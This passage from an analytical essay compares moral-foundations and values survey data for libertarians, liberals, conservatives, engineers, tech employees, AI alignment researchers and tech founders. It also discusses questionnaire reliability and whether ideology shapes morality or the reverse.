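| Authority | −0.16 | −0.49 | +0.22 |
| Sanctity | −0.97 | −1.24 | −0.10 |

When each foundation is scored relative to the others, the care gap between libertarians and liberals shrinks from 0.95 to about 0.65, and the fairness gap shrinks from 0.67 to 0.37. Libertarians score lower on care than conservatives in absolute terms, but they give it more weight relative to the other foundations.

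In all five rows, libertarians now fall between liberals and conservatives. Haidt's claim that libertarians are not in the middle therefore depends on their low overall scores and on the liberty scales. If the low scores only reflected a habit of giving low ratings, the five foundations alone would make libertarians look like a mixture of liberals and conservatives.

But the correction probably goes too far. If libertarians really care less about all five concerns, subtracting their average removes a real difference. The correction also creates differences, because each group's corrected scores must add up to zero. Libertarians and liberals have nearly the same loyalty score, but after the correction libertarians appear to value loyalty more, only because they score lower on care and fairness.

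The same correction is fairer with the Schwartz values, because the ten values include many that libertarians rate as highly as anyone else, such as achievement and hedonism. Subtracting each group's average across all ten reduces the gap between libertarians and liberals only from 1.19 to 1.02 on universalism and from 0.64 to 0.47 on benevolence. A habit of giving low ratings therefore doesn't fully explain why libertarians show less concern for others than liberals do. Libertarians also remain 0.27 below conservatives on benevolence, which suggests they are less concerned about the people close to them, but the results for care in general depend on the measure.

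### How good is the questionnaire?

The MFQ is only moderately reliable. In a sample of 28,596 people that Haidt analysed, alpha was 0.71 for care, 0.69 for fairness, 0.70 for loyalty, 0.75 for authority and 0.85 for sanctity. Atari and colleagues report that alpha often falls below the usual standard of 0.70 in more diverse or representative samples, and that the care and fairness scales are especially unreliable in most countries outside the West.

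Low reliability alone can't explain the libertarian result. Random error adds to the spread of scores within each group, which makes effect sizes smaller. With an alpha of 0.71, an observed effect of −1.15 on care would be about −1.37 on a perfectly reliable scale.

A more serious problem is that an item may mean different things to different groups. Researchers who tested the 20-item version in 27 countries found that scores were not comparable between countries, and Atari and two colleagues found the same when they compared Iranians with Americans. The items also may not measure five separate things. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) found that existing statistical models of the MFQ fit people's answers poorly, and proposed one that fits better.

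Political groups may also interpret the items differently, as with the fairness item about inheritance. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports that even the differences between liberals and conservatives varied when experiments changed which group the items were about.

On the MFQ-2, libertarians would presumably score low on equality and fairly high on proportionality, but Atari and colleagues note that some Americans who are economically conservative and socially liberal take merit into account and also want to reduce inequality.

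In the research behind the new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, proportionality went together with loyalty, authority and sanctity, so *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* predicts that all four rise with conservatism. Libertarians may well be an exception, scoring high on proportionality but low on the other three. Splitting fairness in two does not explain their low care scores, though.

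### Do moral foundations cause ideology?

Moral foundations theory has usually treated moral intuitions as a cause of political views. Iyer and colleagues similarly propose that people who feel less empathy and dislike interference come to value liberty over care, and then find libertarianism appealing. Of the statistical models they compared, the ones that fit their data best were those in which personality influenced moral values, which in turn influenced whether people called themselves libertarian. But they acknowledge that correlations can't establish causation. They also think the influence probably runs both ways, since someone who has discovered libertarianism may find it easier to reject statements in favour of altruism.

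Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, studied the problem with panel data, in which the same people answer questions more than once. If moral concerns shape politics, people's foundation scores should help predict their later politics, beyond what their earlier politics already predict. If politics shapes moral concerns, people's politics should predict their later foundation scores better than their foundation scores predict their later politics.

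The researchers studied more than 1,000 people from the American National Election Studies, over 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals* reports that foundation scores did not predict later ideology, while ideology was two or three times better at predicting later foundation scores. Political attitudes were also more stable over time. Hatemi warned that prediction doesn't prove causation, and in their summary the researchers claim only "some evidence" that ideology is the better predictor.

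The dispute began with a study of Australian twins, *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), which found little sign that people inherit their foundation scores. The scores also changed considerably over about 18 months, while participants' ideology hardly changed, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology*.

Haidt replied that the twin study had barely measured the foundations. On the first occasion, it used two items for each foundation, and his team had dropped three of those ten items from the MFQ because they worked badly. In his own data, average reliability (alpha) fell from 0.74 with six items per foundation to 0.53 with those two. The study measured ideology, by contrast, with a 23-item scale. He compared this to having his eight-year-old son draw one mountain while he photographed another, then repeating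 both two years later, when the drawn mountain would seem to have changed more.

The same problem can distort a comparison of predictions. Suppose that care influences politics, but half the variation in care scores is noise. Care scores will then predict later politics poorly, and a well-measured ideology will look like the more powerful cause. The twin study defended its short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with four-item scales. But the four items included the original two, so some correlation was guaranteed, and Haidt got 0.74 when he tried the same calculation with random digits.

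The 2019 paper was partly an answer to this criticism, and Hatemi and colleagues found no evidence that poor measurement explained the earlier results. Haidt told Khazan, in *What Your Politics Do to Your Morals*, that the Australian data were still invalid and that in the other samples outside events, such as Donald Trump's election, might have changed people's politics without changing their foundation scores. Hatemi responded that the Australian measures were the recommended ones at the time.

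Haidt's argument about outside events is weaker than his argument about measurement. The American National Election Studies data came from 2008, eight years before Trump's election. And if events had changed people's politics but not their moral concerns, their politics should have been the less stable of the two, but it was more stable. As for measurement, *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* treats the MFQ's low stability over time as evidence against deep, inherited moral intuitions, but a noisy questionnaire would produce low stability too.

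Haidt also doesn't expect small moral changes to affect people's politics. Someone who becomes more compassionate after travelling in a poor country won't necessarily change parties, because political identity is tied to friends, family and reputation.

Later evidence on heritability favours Haidt. Two twin studies by Zakharin and Bates (2022), with 2,020 participants in total, found significant heritability for two broad factors, one combining care and fairness and the other combining loyalty, authority and sanctity. This doesn't settle whether moral foundations shape political views or the reverse, since political views are also partly heritable.

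Iyer and colleagues rely heavily on personality measures, which raise the same difficulty. *Reconsidering the link between self-reported personality traits and political preferences* combined panel studies from three countries with two experiments and found that people's politics slightly changed how they described their own personalities, about as much as personality affected their politics. So a libertarian who reports little empathy may have been drawn to libertarianism by his temperament, or he may have learned from other libertarians to describe himself that way.

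## What do engineers score on the same questionnaire?

Researchers have rarely given the MFQ to engineers. The best evidence about working engineers is one survey of 515 Americans, and a few other studies cover engineering students. The survey suggests that engineers in computing score roughly like politically moderate Americans, and well above libertarians on care. But none of these studies measured liberty, so they can't show whether engineers share the trait that most sets libertarians apart.

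### A survey of working engineers

For *Political Ideologies and Moral Foundations of Engineering Professionals in the United States* (2023), Kim and Jesiek surveyed engineers in autumn 2020. They recruited through alumni associations and social media, and most participants came from LinkedIn. To qualify, people had to live in the United States, have a degree in engineering, technology or a related field, have graduated more than three years earlier, and have a current or recent full-time technical job in industry. Of the 651 people who started the survey, 515 finished it and qualified. About 79% of them were men, 61% were white and 24% were Asian.

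Only 87 of the 515 worked in the sector labeled computers, electronics and IT. The category depends on the employer, so it groups a programmer at a software company with a circuit designer and leaves out a programmer at a carmaker. These 87 people are still the closest match to technology workers in the study.

The survey was part of a larger project on how workplaces shape engineers' morals. *Organizational Culture and Engineers’ Moral Values Across Industry Sectors* (Kim, Jesiek and colleagues, 2021) described the project and predicted that moral values would vary by industry. The results only partly supported this prediction. Kim and Jesiek merged 15 sectors into five groups and adjusted for position, age, sex and race. The table shows how many points, out of 30, each of the other four groups scored above or below IT engineers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

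| Sector | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, oil and gas | −1.21 | 0.00 | +1.56* | +1.58* | +1.40 |
| Infrastructure, government and defence | −0.41 | −0.55 | +0.12 | +1.69* | +1.12 |
| Consumer goods, healthcare and consulting | −0.26 | −0.71 | +0.31 | +1.68* | +1.05 |
| Others | +0.21 | −0.64 | +1.69 | +2.68* | +2.65* |

IT engineers scored lower on authority than every other group, and lower on loyalty than engineers in manufacturing. The sectors did not differ significantly on care or fairness. If IT engineers were unusually libertarian, one would expect them to differ on care and fairness, since those are the main differences between libertarians and liberals, who both score low on authority and loyalty.

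The differences on authority are also fairly small. A gap of 1.6 points out of 30 is about a quarter of a step per item, whereas libertarians and conservatives differ by more than a full step. The four authority results are also not fully independent, because each compares another group with the same 87 people. If those 87 scored low on authority by chance, all four differences would appear.

Scores differed by age, sex and race at least as much as by sector. Women scored 2.0 points higher than men on care and 1.6 points higher on fairness, but 1.8 points lower on loyalty. Engineers aged 50 or over scored higher than those aged 30 to 49 on authority and sanctity. Asian engineers scored higher than white engineers on all five foundations, by between 1.6 and 2.3 points. Kim and Jesiek suggest that this reflects cultural differences, which may include how people interpret the items. Their sample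 was too small to test whether the items meant the same thing to both groups.

Together, these characteristics explained only 6% to 9% of the variation in each foundation score, so knowing an engineer's sector, rank, age, sex and race helps little in predicting his or her answers. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because the scales were not very reliable in this sample (Cronbach's alpha was 0.63 for care and 0.59 for fairness).

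### The engineers' politics

Participants also rated their politics from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative). The overall average was 3.80, slightly on the liberal side of neutral. IT engineers averaged 3.40, the second most liberal of the 15 sectors after retail, which averaged 2.50 but had only ten engineers. The automotive sector was the most conservative, at 4.39.

Individual engineers differed widely from these averages. The standard deviation among IT engineers was 1.76, so many of them must have placed themselves on the conservative side. The unadjusted differences between the 15 sectors were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). Manufacturing and IT differed significantly only after Kim and Jesiek merged the sectors and adjusted for the other characteristics.

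Rank showed a clearer pattern.

| Position | Number of engineers | Average politics (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 34 | 3.26 |
| Individual contributor | 189 | 3.48 |
| Project manager | 105 | 3.63 |
| Mid-level manager | 76 | 4.24 |
| Top-level manager | 58 | 4.28 |
| Executive | 53 | 4.51 |

Engineers from mid-level manager upward were more conservative than junior engineers, even after adjustment for age, sex, race and sector. Kim and Jesiek can't tell whether companies promote conservative engineers more often or engineers become more conservative as they rise. Either way, the people who run engineering companies may differ politically from the people who do most of the engineering. But the 53 executives came from all sectors, so we can infer little about the politics of software executives from the average of 4.51, and nothing about founders. Senior and junior engineers did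 not differ significantly on the five foundations themselves.

The survey's findings fit poorly with the older idea that engineering is a conservative profession. Kim and Jesiek cite several scholars who saw conservatism in the profession's respect for merit and its ties to the military. The only earlier figures Kim and Jesiek found on practising engineers' politics came from two Massachusetts companies in 1972, where 53% of engineers called themselves Republicans, compared with 30% of the public. By 2020, engineers' politics were much more mixed.

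The political data don't identify libertarians. Participants could choose "Other" and describe their views, but the researchers converted these answers to the seven-point scale when they cleaned the data. An engineer who wrote "libertarian" would have ended up somewhere between strongly liberal and strongly conservative. Libertarians lean right on economics and left on social issues, so their score could fall almost anywhere on that scale. An average of 3.40 could come from mild liberals, or from strong liberals mixed with some libertarians and conservatives.

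The MFQ did at least predict engineers' politics in the usual way. Adding the five foundation scores to a linear model raised the share of political variation it explained from 15% to 48%, and the political difference between engineers in manufacturing and IT was no longer significant. So engineers in manufacturing seem to be more conservative largely because their moral profiles are different, though the causation could run the other way.

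### How close are IT engineers to libertarians?

Kim and Jesiek don't give average MFQ scores for each sector, but their regressions make a rough comparison possible. Each regression starts with an intercept, the predicted score of a reference person, and adds or subtracts points for each way another person differs. The reference person is a white man aged 30 to 49 who works in IT, in a position no higher than project manager. His predicted care score is 20.5 out of 30. The predicted score for a woman who is otherwise the same is about 2.0 points higher, at 22.6.

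Dividing the five intercepts by six gives per-item averages of 3.42 for care, 3.44 for fairness, 2.35 for loyalty, 2.24 for authority and 2.05 for sanctity. These can then be compared with the averages for liberals, libertarians and conservatives from Iyer and colleagues, and with those for politically moderate Americans on the scoring sheet by Graham and colleagues.

In the table, a positive gap means IT engineers scored higher than the comparison group. The distance between two profiles is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. For IT engineers and liberals, the squared gaps on the five foundations are 0.066, 0.104, 0.046, 0.015 and 0.468. They add up to 0.699, so the distance is 0.84.

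| Compared with | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.31 | −0.51 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| Liberals | −0.26 | −0.32 | +0.21 | +0.12 | +0.68 | 0.84 |
| Libertarians | +0.69 | +0.35 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.70 | 1.06 |
| Conservatives | +0.39 | +0.42 | −0.77 | −1.08 | −0.95 | 1.72 |

IT engineers score closest to moderates, and closer to liberals than to libertarians. Their scores on care and fairness are almost identical to those of moderates. They differ from moderates mainly in caring less about authority and loyalty.

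The engineers are clearly closer to liberals than to libertarians only on care, where they are almost three quarters of the way from libertarians to liberals. On fairness, they are about halfway between the two groups. An engineer with these scores would typically consider cruelty and suffering a good deal more relevant to right and wrong than a libertarian would, though slightly less relevant than a liberal would.

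The result is sensitive to small changes. If the true care score of IT engineers were 0.2 lower, they would be almost equally far from liberals (0.92) and libertarians (0.94). An error of that size is quite possible with only 87 IT engineers and a noisy care scale.

The order of the groups also depends on whether one corrects for people's general tendency to give high or low ratings. After subtracting each group's average across the five foundations, the IT engineers are 0.49 from moderates, 0.61 from libertarians, 0.81 from liberals and 1.48 from conservatives, so libertarians are now closer than liberals. This probably overcorrects, as it did in the comparison of political groups. But moderates are nearest with or without the correction, so "moderate" is the safest description of the IT engineers.

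There are other reasons to treat these distances as only indicative:

- The political groups came to a website about morality and chose to take questionnaires there, while the engineers answered a request on LinkedIn or from an alumni association.
- The engineers answered in 2020, and the libertarians, liberals and conservatives answered between 2007 and 2011. What it means to be a liberal may have changed in between.
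- The reference engineer is a man, while about half the liberals were women. Women in the engineering survey scored higher on care, so the engineers would probably be closer to liberal men than to liberals in general.

The same regression places a white woman of the same age and rank in IT 0.59 from liberals and 1.35 from libertarians. A man of the same age and rank in manufacturing is almost equally far from liberals (1.24), libertarians (1.22) and conservatives (1.28), but only 0.34 from moderates. Engineers in this survey therefore do not share one moral profile, and women in IT are the least libertarian of the three groups.

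The IT engineers' average could also hide a large libertarian minority. A group with three typical liberals for every typical libertarian would average 3.44 on care, almost the same as the engineers. Such a group would be 25% libertarian, compared with only 7.6% of visitors to the 2012 study's website, yet its average would be only slightly lower than that of liberals. To rule this out, researchers would need to see how individual engineers' scores are distributed, preferably with a cluster analysis like the one that found a mostly libertarian group in the 2012 study.

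### Engineering students

*Exploring the Relationship between Moral Intuitions and Ethics Education* (Frye and Streiner, 2025) has the largest sample of engineers or future engineers, with MFQ answers collected from 1,668 first-year engineering students between 2021 and 2024. The American students attended the University of Pittsburgh and the Colorado School of Mines, the Dutch students attended Delft University of Technology, and the Chinese students attended four universities.

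| Group | Students | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,122 | 3.58 | 3.82 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.66 |
| Netherlands | 166 | 3.30 | 3.71 | 2.43 | 2.55 | 2.78 |
| China | 380 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 3.25 | 2.52 | 2.73 |
| Left-leaning, all countries | 909 | 3.49 | 3.78 | 2.35 | 2.17 | 2.48 |
| Moderate, all countries | 481 | 3.34 | 3.68 | 2.73 | 2.59 | 2.85 |
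| Right-leaning, all countries | 278 | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 3.09 |

None of these groups has the libertarian profile. The American students' care and fairness scores are close to those of liberals in the 2012 study. The Chinese students come nearest to libertarians on care, at 2.91, but they also have the highest loyalty score of any group in the table, a full point above the libertarian average.

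Left-leaning students scored puzzlingly high on sanctity, averaging 2.48 compared with 1.37 for liberals in the 2012 study. Some of this gap may come from the earlier sample, since a website about morality might attract unusually secular liberals. But the gap is large, and the students also rated sanctity above authority, while the IT engineers did the reverse. It would be unwise to rely on the students' sanctity scores until another study replicates them.

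The political question offered five answers from very liberal to very conservative, so libertarian students again had to choose something else. Frye and Streiner also reported averages without testing whether the differences between groups were significant. Random error should be small in the averages for the 1,122 American students, but larger in those for the 166 Dutch students.

First-year students have barely started studying engineering, so their scores mostly reflect what kind of people choose the subject. Students who had taken some form of ethics education scored 0.35 higher on loyalty than those who had not, and slightly lower on care and fairness. The teaching may not have caused these differences, because the Chinese students differ from the Americans in the same directions and may have been more likely to have taken ethics classes.

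Beever and Pinkert (2019), in *Preliminary Results from a Survey of Moral Foundations Across Engineering Subdisciplines*, gave the MFQ to teachers, graduate students and undergraduates at one large American research university. They expected people in the same branch of engineering to be more like each other than like people in other branches. The plan for a related project, described in the Online Ethics Center's *Intersections of Moral Foundations and Ethics Frameworks in STEM Enculturation*, was to give the questionnaire to science and engineering students at the University of Central Florida and learn how their values affect recruitment and retention in these subjects. Clancy (2020), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Foundations among Engineering Students in China*, combined the MFQ with a test of reasoning about ethical problems in engineering and science, to study how culture, education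 and moral dispositions affect such reasoning.

Most of this research compares engineers with other engineers. Neither Kim and Jesiek nor Frye and Streiner gave the same survey to lawyers, nurses or history students, so any claim that engineers differ from other people relies on comparing separate samples. Surveying engineering and humanities students at the same university would be cheap and would avoid most of the problems with the distance calculation.

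### The missing liberty scores

The more important gap is the lack of liberty scores. Two programmers could give identical answers to all 30 MFQ items even if one thinks taxation is barely better than theft and the other wants the government to pay for everyone's health care. Their scores wouldn't show this disagreement, even though libertarians and liberals differ most on this issue.

The care scores are weak evidence about engineers' views on economic liberty, because people who score high on economic liberty tend to score lower on care and fairness. They suggest that IT engineers probably value economic liberty somewhat more than liberals do. But economic liberty is the largest part of the libertarian profile, and inferring it from its correlation with smaller parts is risky, especially in an occupation where that correlation might be different. The 515 engineers were not asked the nine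 liberty items, which would have taken them a minute or two to answer.

There seem to be no published MFQ scores for programmers or computer science students. Researchers have surveyed both groups, but on subjects that can't substitute for a moral profile. Smith, Bird and Zimmermann, in *Beliefs, Practices, and Personalities of Software Engineers*, collected 797 responses at a large software company about work practices, beliefs and personality. Kreth, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students*, studied whether future programmers feel responsible for the effects of technology on society.

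### AI alignment researchers

One survey of people who work on AI did measure liberty. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. AE Studio, a company that itself works on alignment, ran the survey. It recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the field discuss their work, and promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent. Most of the researchers were under 30, and 84% were men. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative.

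AE Studio used a revised version of the MFQ that scores traditionalism, compassion and liberty. *Reanalysing the factor structure* (Harper and Rhodes, 2021) found the same three factors in the answers of 428 British voters, then checked the result with 322 others. Traditionalism covers authority, loyalty and social stability. Compassion covers empathy, care for vulnerable people and fairness.

The alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Their liberty scores roughly followed a bell curve that leaned slightly towards liberty. The group doesn't look mostly libertarian, since libertarians would presumably cluster at the high end of the liberty scale and score lower on compassion.

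A comparison with effective altruists is weak evidence that alignment researchers resemble libertarians. AE Studio surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and careful reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the effective altruists on liberty and significantly lower on compassion. But effective altruists are unusually compassionate, and about 80% of those surveyed called themselves progressive. Someone can be less compassionate than they are and still care about other people much more than the average libertarian does.

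These results can't be compared with the 2012 averages because the scales are different. The revised questionnaire also combines personal autonomy, resistance to government control and the right to personal wealth in one liberty score. A researcher who supports both drug legalization and high taxes might therefore score in the middle, as might someone with no strong views on either.

The sample is also open to dispute. One commenter, who had abandoned the survey halfway through, suspected that it had mainly attracted junior people who didn't value their time highly. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents were funded for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. That reasonably answers the complaint about experience, but it doesn't show that the respondents are typical of AI developers, since people who choose to work on alignment may have quite different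 moral concerns from those who build and sell the systems. Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, but others worked at universities, small research groups and training programmes.

Of the personality and moral scores AE Studio used, liberty was the best single predictor of whether researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. More than 60% of the researchers supported a pause. Presumably those who valued liberty most were warier of one, because it would probably require governments to restrict what companies and researchers may do.

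## Do technology workers and founders value liberty as libertarians do?

Researchers never asked the engineers who took the MFQ about liberty, so estimates of their liberty scores must rely on surveys of values and policy views. These surveys suggest that technology employees lean left and value economic liberty much less than libertarians do. Founders are harder to classify because in 2017 they opposed business regulation about as strongly as Republican donors did, but most also wanted higher taxes on the rich.

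Founders and employees need separate treatment, partly because founders have more say over what a company makes. For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024, and 81% thought the personal beliefs of their CEO or founder influenced the company's products "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

### Developers in Europe

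In *The high-tech elite?*, Be'ery and Epstein (2025) used data from the 2012 to 2020 rounds of the European Social Survey, which regularly asks representative samples of Europeans about the Schwartz values. They identified technology workers by occupation, using the standard statistical definition of information and communications technology specialists, and separated developers, who design and build systems, from other specialists such as IT support and quality assurance staff. Their regressions compared people within the same country and survey round, so that a difference between Sweden and Poland, for example, would not be mistaken for a difference between technology workers and everyone else.

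European technology workers valued openness to change, individualism and universalism, and put little weight on conservative values. Developers differed clearly from both people in other occupations and non-developers in technology. The non-developers had much the same values as managers and other professionals.

*The High-Tech Elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2023), an earlier conference version with preliminary results, found that technology workers scored above the general population on universalism, or concern for all people, but below it on benevolence, or concern for the people close to them. Workers in other elite occupations differed from the general population in the same direction on both values.

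The table compares these results with the Schwartz scores that Iyer and colleagues collected from 10,071 Americans, including 1,213 libertarians. The last column describes technology workers relative to the European public. For three values, it gives the result for the broader group that the value belongs to.

| Schwartz value | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives | European technology workers |
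|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.36 | 5.13 | 4.79 | Higher (openness to change) |
| Universalism | 3.65 | 4.84 | 3.51 | Higher |
| Benevolence | 4.01 | 4.65 | 4.53 | Lower |
| Tradition | 1.73 | 1.93 | 3.23 | Lower (conservation) |
| Achievement | 4.35 | 4.25 | 4.37 | Higher (self-enhancement) |

Technology workers share about half of the libertarian pattern. Like libertarians, they value independence, care little for tradition and give benevolence less weight than other people do. But liberals also value independence and care little for tradition, so of these three values, only the low weight on benevolence suggests a libertarian rather than a liberal.

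On universalism, however, libertarians and European developers appear to differ clearly. Libertarians score far below liberals (*d* = −1.06), and the gap is almost as large among men alone (−1.03), so the high share of men among libertarians does not explain it. They score only slightly above conservatives. A general public that included both liberals and conservatives would probably score between those two groups, which would put libertarians below the public and European developers above it.

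Among the American volunteers, people who scored high on economic liberty tended to score low on universalism. If the same is true of European developers, they probably score closer to liberals than to libertarians on economic liberty. But universalism doesn't measure economic liberty directly, and someone can care about all of humanity while thinking that free markets serve it best.

The occupational differences shrank when the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and income. *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (2025), published by Epstein and Be'ery's university, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suggests that technology workers' values may be distinctive partly because so many of them are young, affluent, well-educated men. These demographics help explain the difference but do not remove it, because if most programmers are young men with degrees, that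 group's values will be the most common among programmers.

### American employees

Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling's *Liberal and anti-establishment* (2023) compared American technology workers with employees in other industries and found that the technology workers held an unusual combination of left-liberal and anti-establishment views. In the Institute for Futures Studies' interview *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling said that left-liberal values include social equality, economic redistribution and environmentalism. He said that anti-establishment values involve a dislike of established authority, which people may express by rejecting mainstream media or criticizing the two-party system.

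Only employees in arts and entertainment were more liberal than technology workers, and no sector was more anti-establishment. A press release from the same institute, *Why AI is so alert to racism*, claims that technology employees are the most left-wing of all, which contradicts Selling's ranking. As evidence of their left-wing sympathies, it cites their disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, in 2020.

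Distrust of authority fits the strong dislike of restrictions that libertarians report, but people who back Sanders want the government to tax and spend much more. They would presumably agree that the government should do more for the common good even if this limits individual choice, and agreeing with that item lowers a person's economic liberty score.

These results may not hold outside the United States. *Let this sink in* (Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2025) found in two international surveys that technology workers elsewhere tend to share their American counterparts' cultural liberalism, but not their economic preferences or their hostility to the establishment. The evidence on developers' views is therefore more consistent across countries for lifestyle liberty than for economic liberty.

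Few surveys of technology employees offer "libertarian" as an answer. One exception is a survey by the Lincoln Network, which Reason describes as working to bolster libertarian and conservative workers in the industry. The Lincoln Network and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed technical and non-technical staff across the country in October and November 2018 (Lincoln Network, *2019 Viewpoint Inclusion Survey Report*, 2019). Nearly 2,000 people took part (Lincoln Network, *New survey suggests tech companies sabotage workplace culture*, 2019).

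Only 3% of the tech employees surveyed called themselves libertarian, while 14% were very liberal, 18% liberal, 33% moderate, 18% conservative and 11% very conservative, according to PJ Media's *Big Tech Employees Think They're Tolerant But Want to Silence 'Dangerous' Speech* (2019).

By contrast, libertarians were the largest group in an earlier Lincoln Network survey of 387 people in California's technology industry, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The share of libertarians in the industry can't have fallen that much in about a year. Presumably the first survey mostly reached people who already knew the organization or shared its complaint that dissenters in Silicon Valley were afraid to speak. That makes it a poor basis for estimating how many technology workers are libertarians.

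The 3% figure is more believable, though far from exact. The survey was still about political tolerance at work, which may have attracted people with grievances, and 29% of the sample was conservative. In Miklian and Hoelscher's Bay Area survey, only 14% of developers leaned right and about 52% leaned left, though some difference is natural because the two surveys covered different places and jobs. The label may also miss people who hold libertarian views but call themselves moderate. Even so, if 3% is roughly right, self-described libertarians are too rare to have much effect on the average employee's moral profile.

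### What founders told researchers in 2017

The best evidence on founders is a survey in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018). In February 2017, the researchers invited 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, to take the survey. They received 691 responses (16%) and analyzed the 603 from US citizens and residents. Most respondents were millionaires. The researchers also put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

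Founders were overwhelmingly liberal on most subjects. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Nearly all (96%) supported same-sex marriage and 79% viewed abortion as a matter of personal choice. They also strongly favoured redistribution:

- 83% supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 76% supported them on people earning over $250,000.
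- 82% supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes.
- 59% wanted more federal spending on the poor, and only 6% wanted less.

Founders, however, showed little support for regulation. Of those surveyed, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier, and 70% thought the government should not regulate Uber as strictly as taxis. Most (74%) wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats and 18% of Democratic donors. On a combined scale, founders' support for regulation was lower than that of ordinary Republicans and close to that of Republican donors.

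The researchers also asked respondents to choose between four combinations of regulation and redistribution. Separately, they asked whether respondents would like to live in a society where the government provided only defence and police, to let people earn whatever they could. The last row of the table shows how many agreed.

| | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) |
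|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% |
| Redistribute only | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% |
| Regulate only | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Agree with the minimal state | 23.5% | 5.1% | 68.4% | 43.8% | 62.5% |

Founders were the only one of these groups in which a majority chose redistribution without tight regulation. Among millionaires in the general public, 30% chose it. *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’* (Gelfand, 2020) takes its title from a nickname for people with these views, who would let markets operate freely and then redistribute the income.

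Malhotra (2023) summarizes the last row in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* by writing that over 75% of founders explicitly rejected libertarian ideology. But the statement about the minimal state is a poor test on its own. Almost 44% of ordinary Democrats agreed with it, but only 4% of them chose neither regulation nor redistribution when made to pick one of the four combinations. Many must have liked the idea of being left alone without wanting to abolish most of the government.

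Founders were more consistent, with about 24% agreeing with the idea of a minimal state and 19% choosing neither regulation nor redistribution. This suggests that perhaps a fifth of founders in 2017 held broadly libertarian economic views. That share is large compared with the share among Democratic donors, but small for an industry with a libertarian reputation. In pilot surveys, very few founders called themselves libertarian.

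### Which part of economic liberty do founders accept?

Founders mostly support economic liberty when it concerns using what one earns. They want business owners to be free to set prices and to hire and fire workers. But they reject the part about keeping what one earns, since large majorities would let the government take more of it.

This makes their score on the economic liberty scale hard to predict. Founders would probably agree with the item about letting owners develop their land. They might well agree that successful business people have a right to enjoy their wealth, because someone can believe this about the money left after tax. But their support for universal health care suggests they would score lower on the item about the common good. They would probably also score lower on the item about giving up sovereignty to join treaties, because they were among the most internationally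 minded groups in the survey.

The four-way choice allows a crude estimate. Suppose that people who chose neither regulation nor redistribution would score 4.27 on economic liberty, the libertarian average, and that those who chose both would score 2.32, the liberal average. Suppose that everyone else would fall halfway between, at about 3.30. The founders' average would then be:

0.193 × 4.27 + 0.179 × 2.32 + 0.629 × 3.30 ≈ 3.3

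The same method gives 2.7 for Democratic donors and 4.0 for Republican donors. Liberals and conservatives on the morality website averaged 2.32 and 3.88, so the method puts the groups in the right order but seems to overstate scores on the left. Most of the founders' estimate reflects the assumption that opposing regulation while supporting redistribution counts as half of the full libertarian position. But for founders to match libertarians, that combination would have to count as almost all of it, which is implausible on a scale where support for government spending lowers the score.

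Founders probably resemble liberals on lifestyle liberty. Their support for same-sex marriage is closer to the 92% among liberals in the 2012 study than to the 69% among libertarians, although national opinion had shifted by 2017. But 82% of founders favoured gun control, which a consistent libertarian would find hard to support.

Founders also differ from libertarians in their concern for people abroad. In data from Iyer and colleagues, libertarians averaged 2.69 on a questionnaire about how strongly people identify with the rest of the world, about the same as conservatives (2.64) and well below liberals (3.41). Among founders, 44% thought trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans, and 56% wanted more immigration. Libertarians often support free trade and immigration too, but their reason is that the government should not stop people from trading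 or moving, whereas founders who want trade policy to favour people abroad are giving the government a moral goal.

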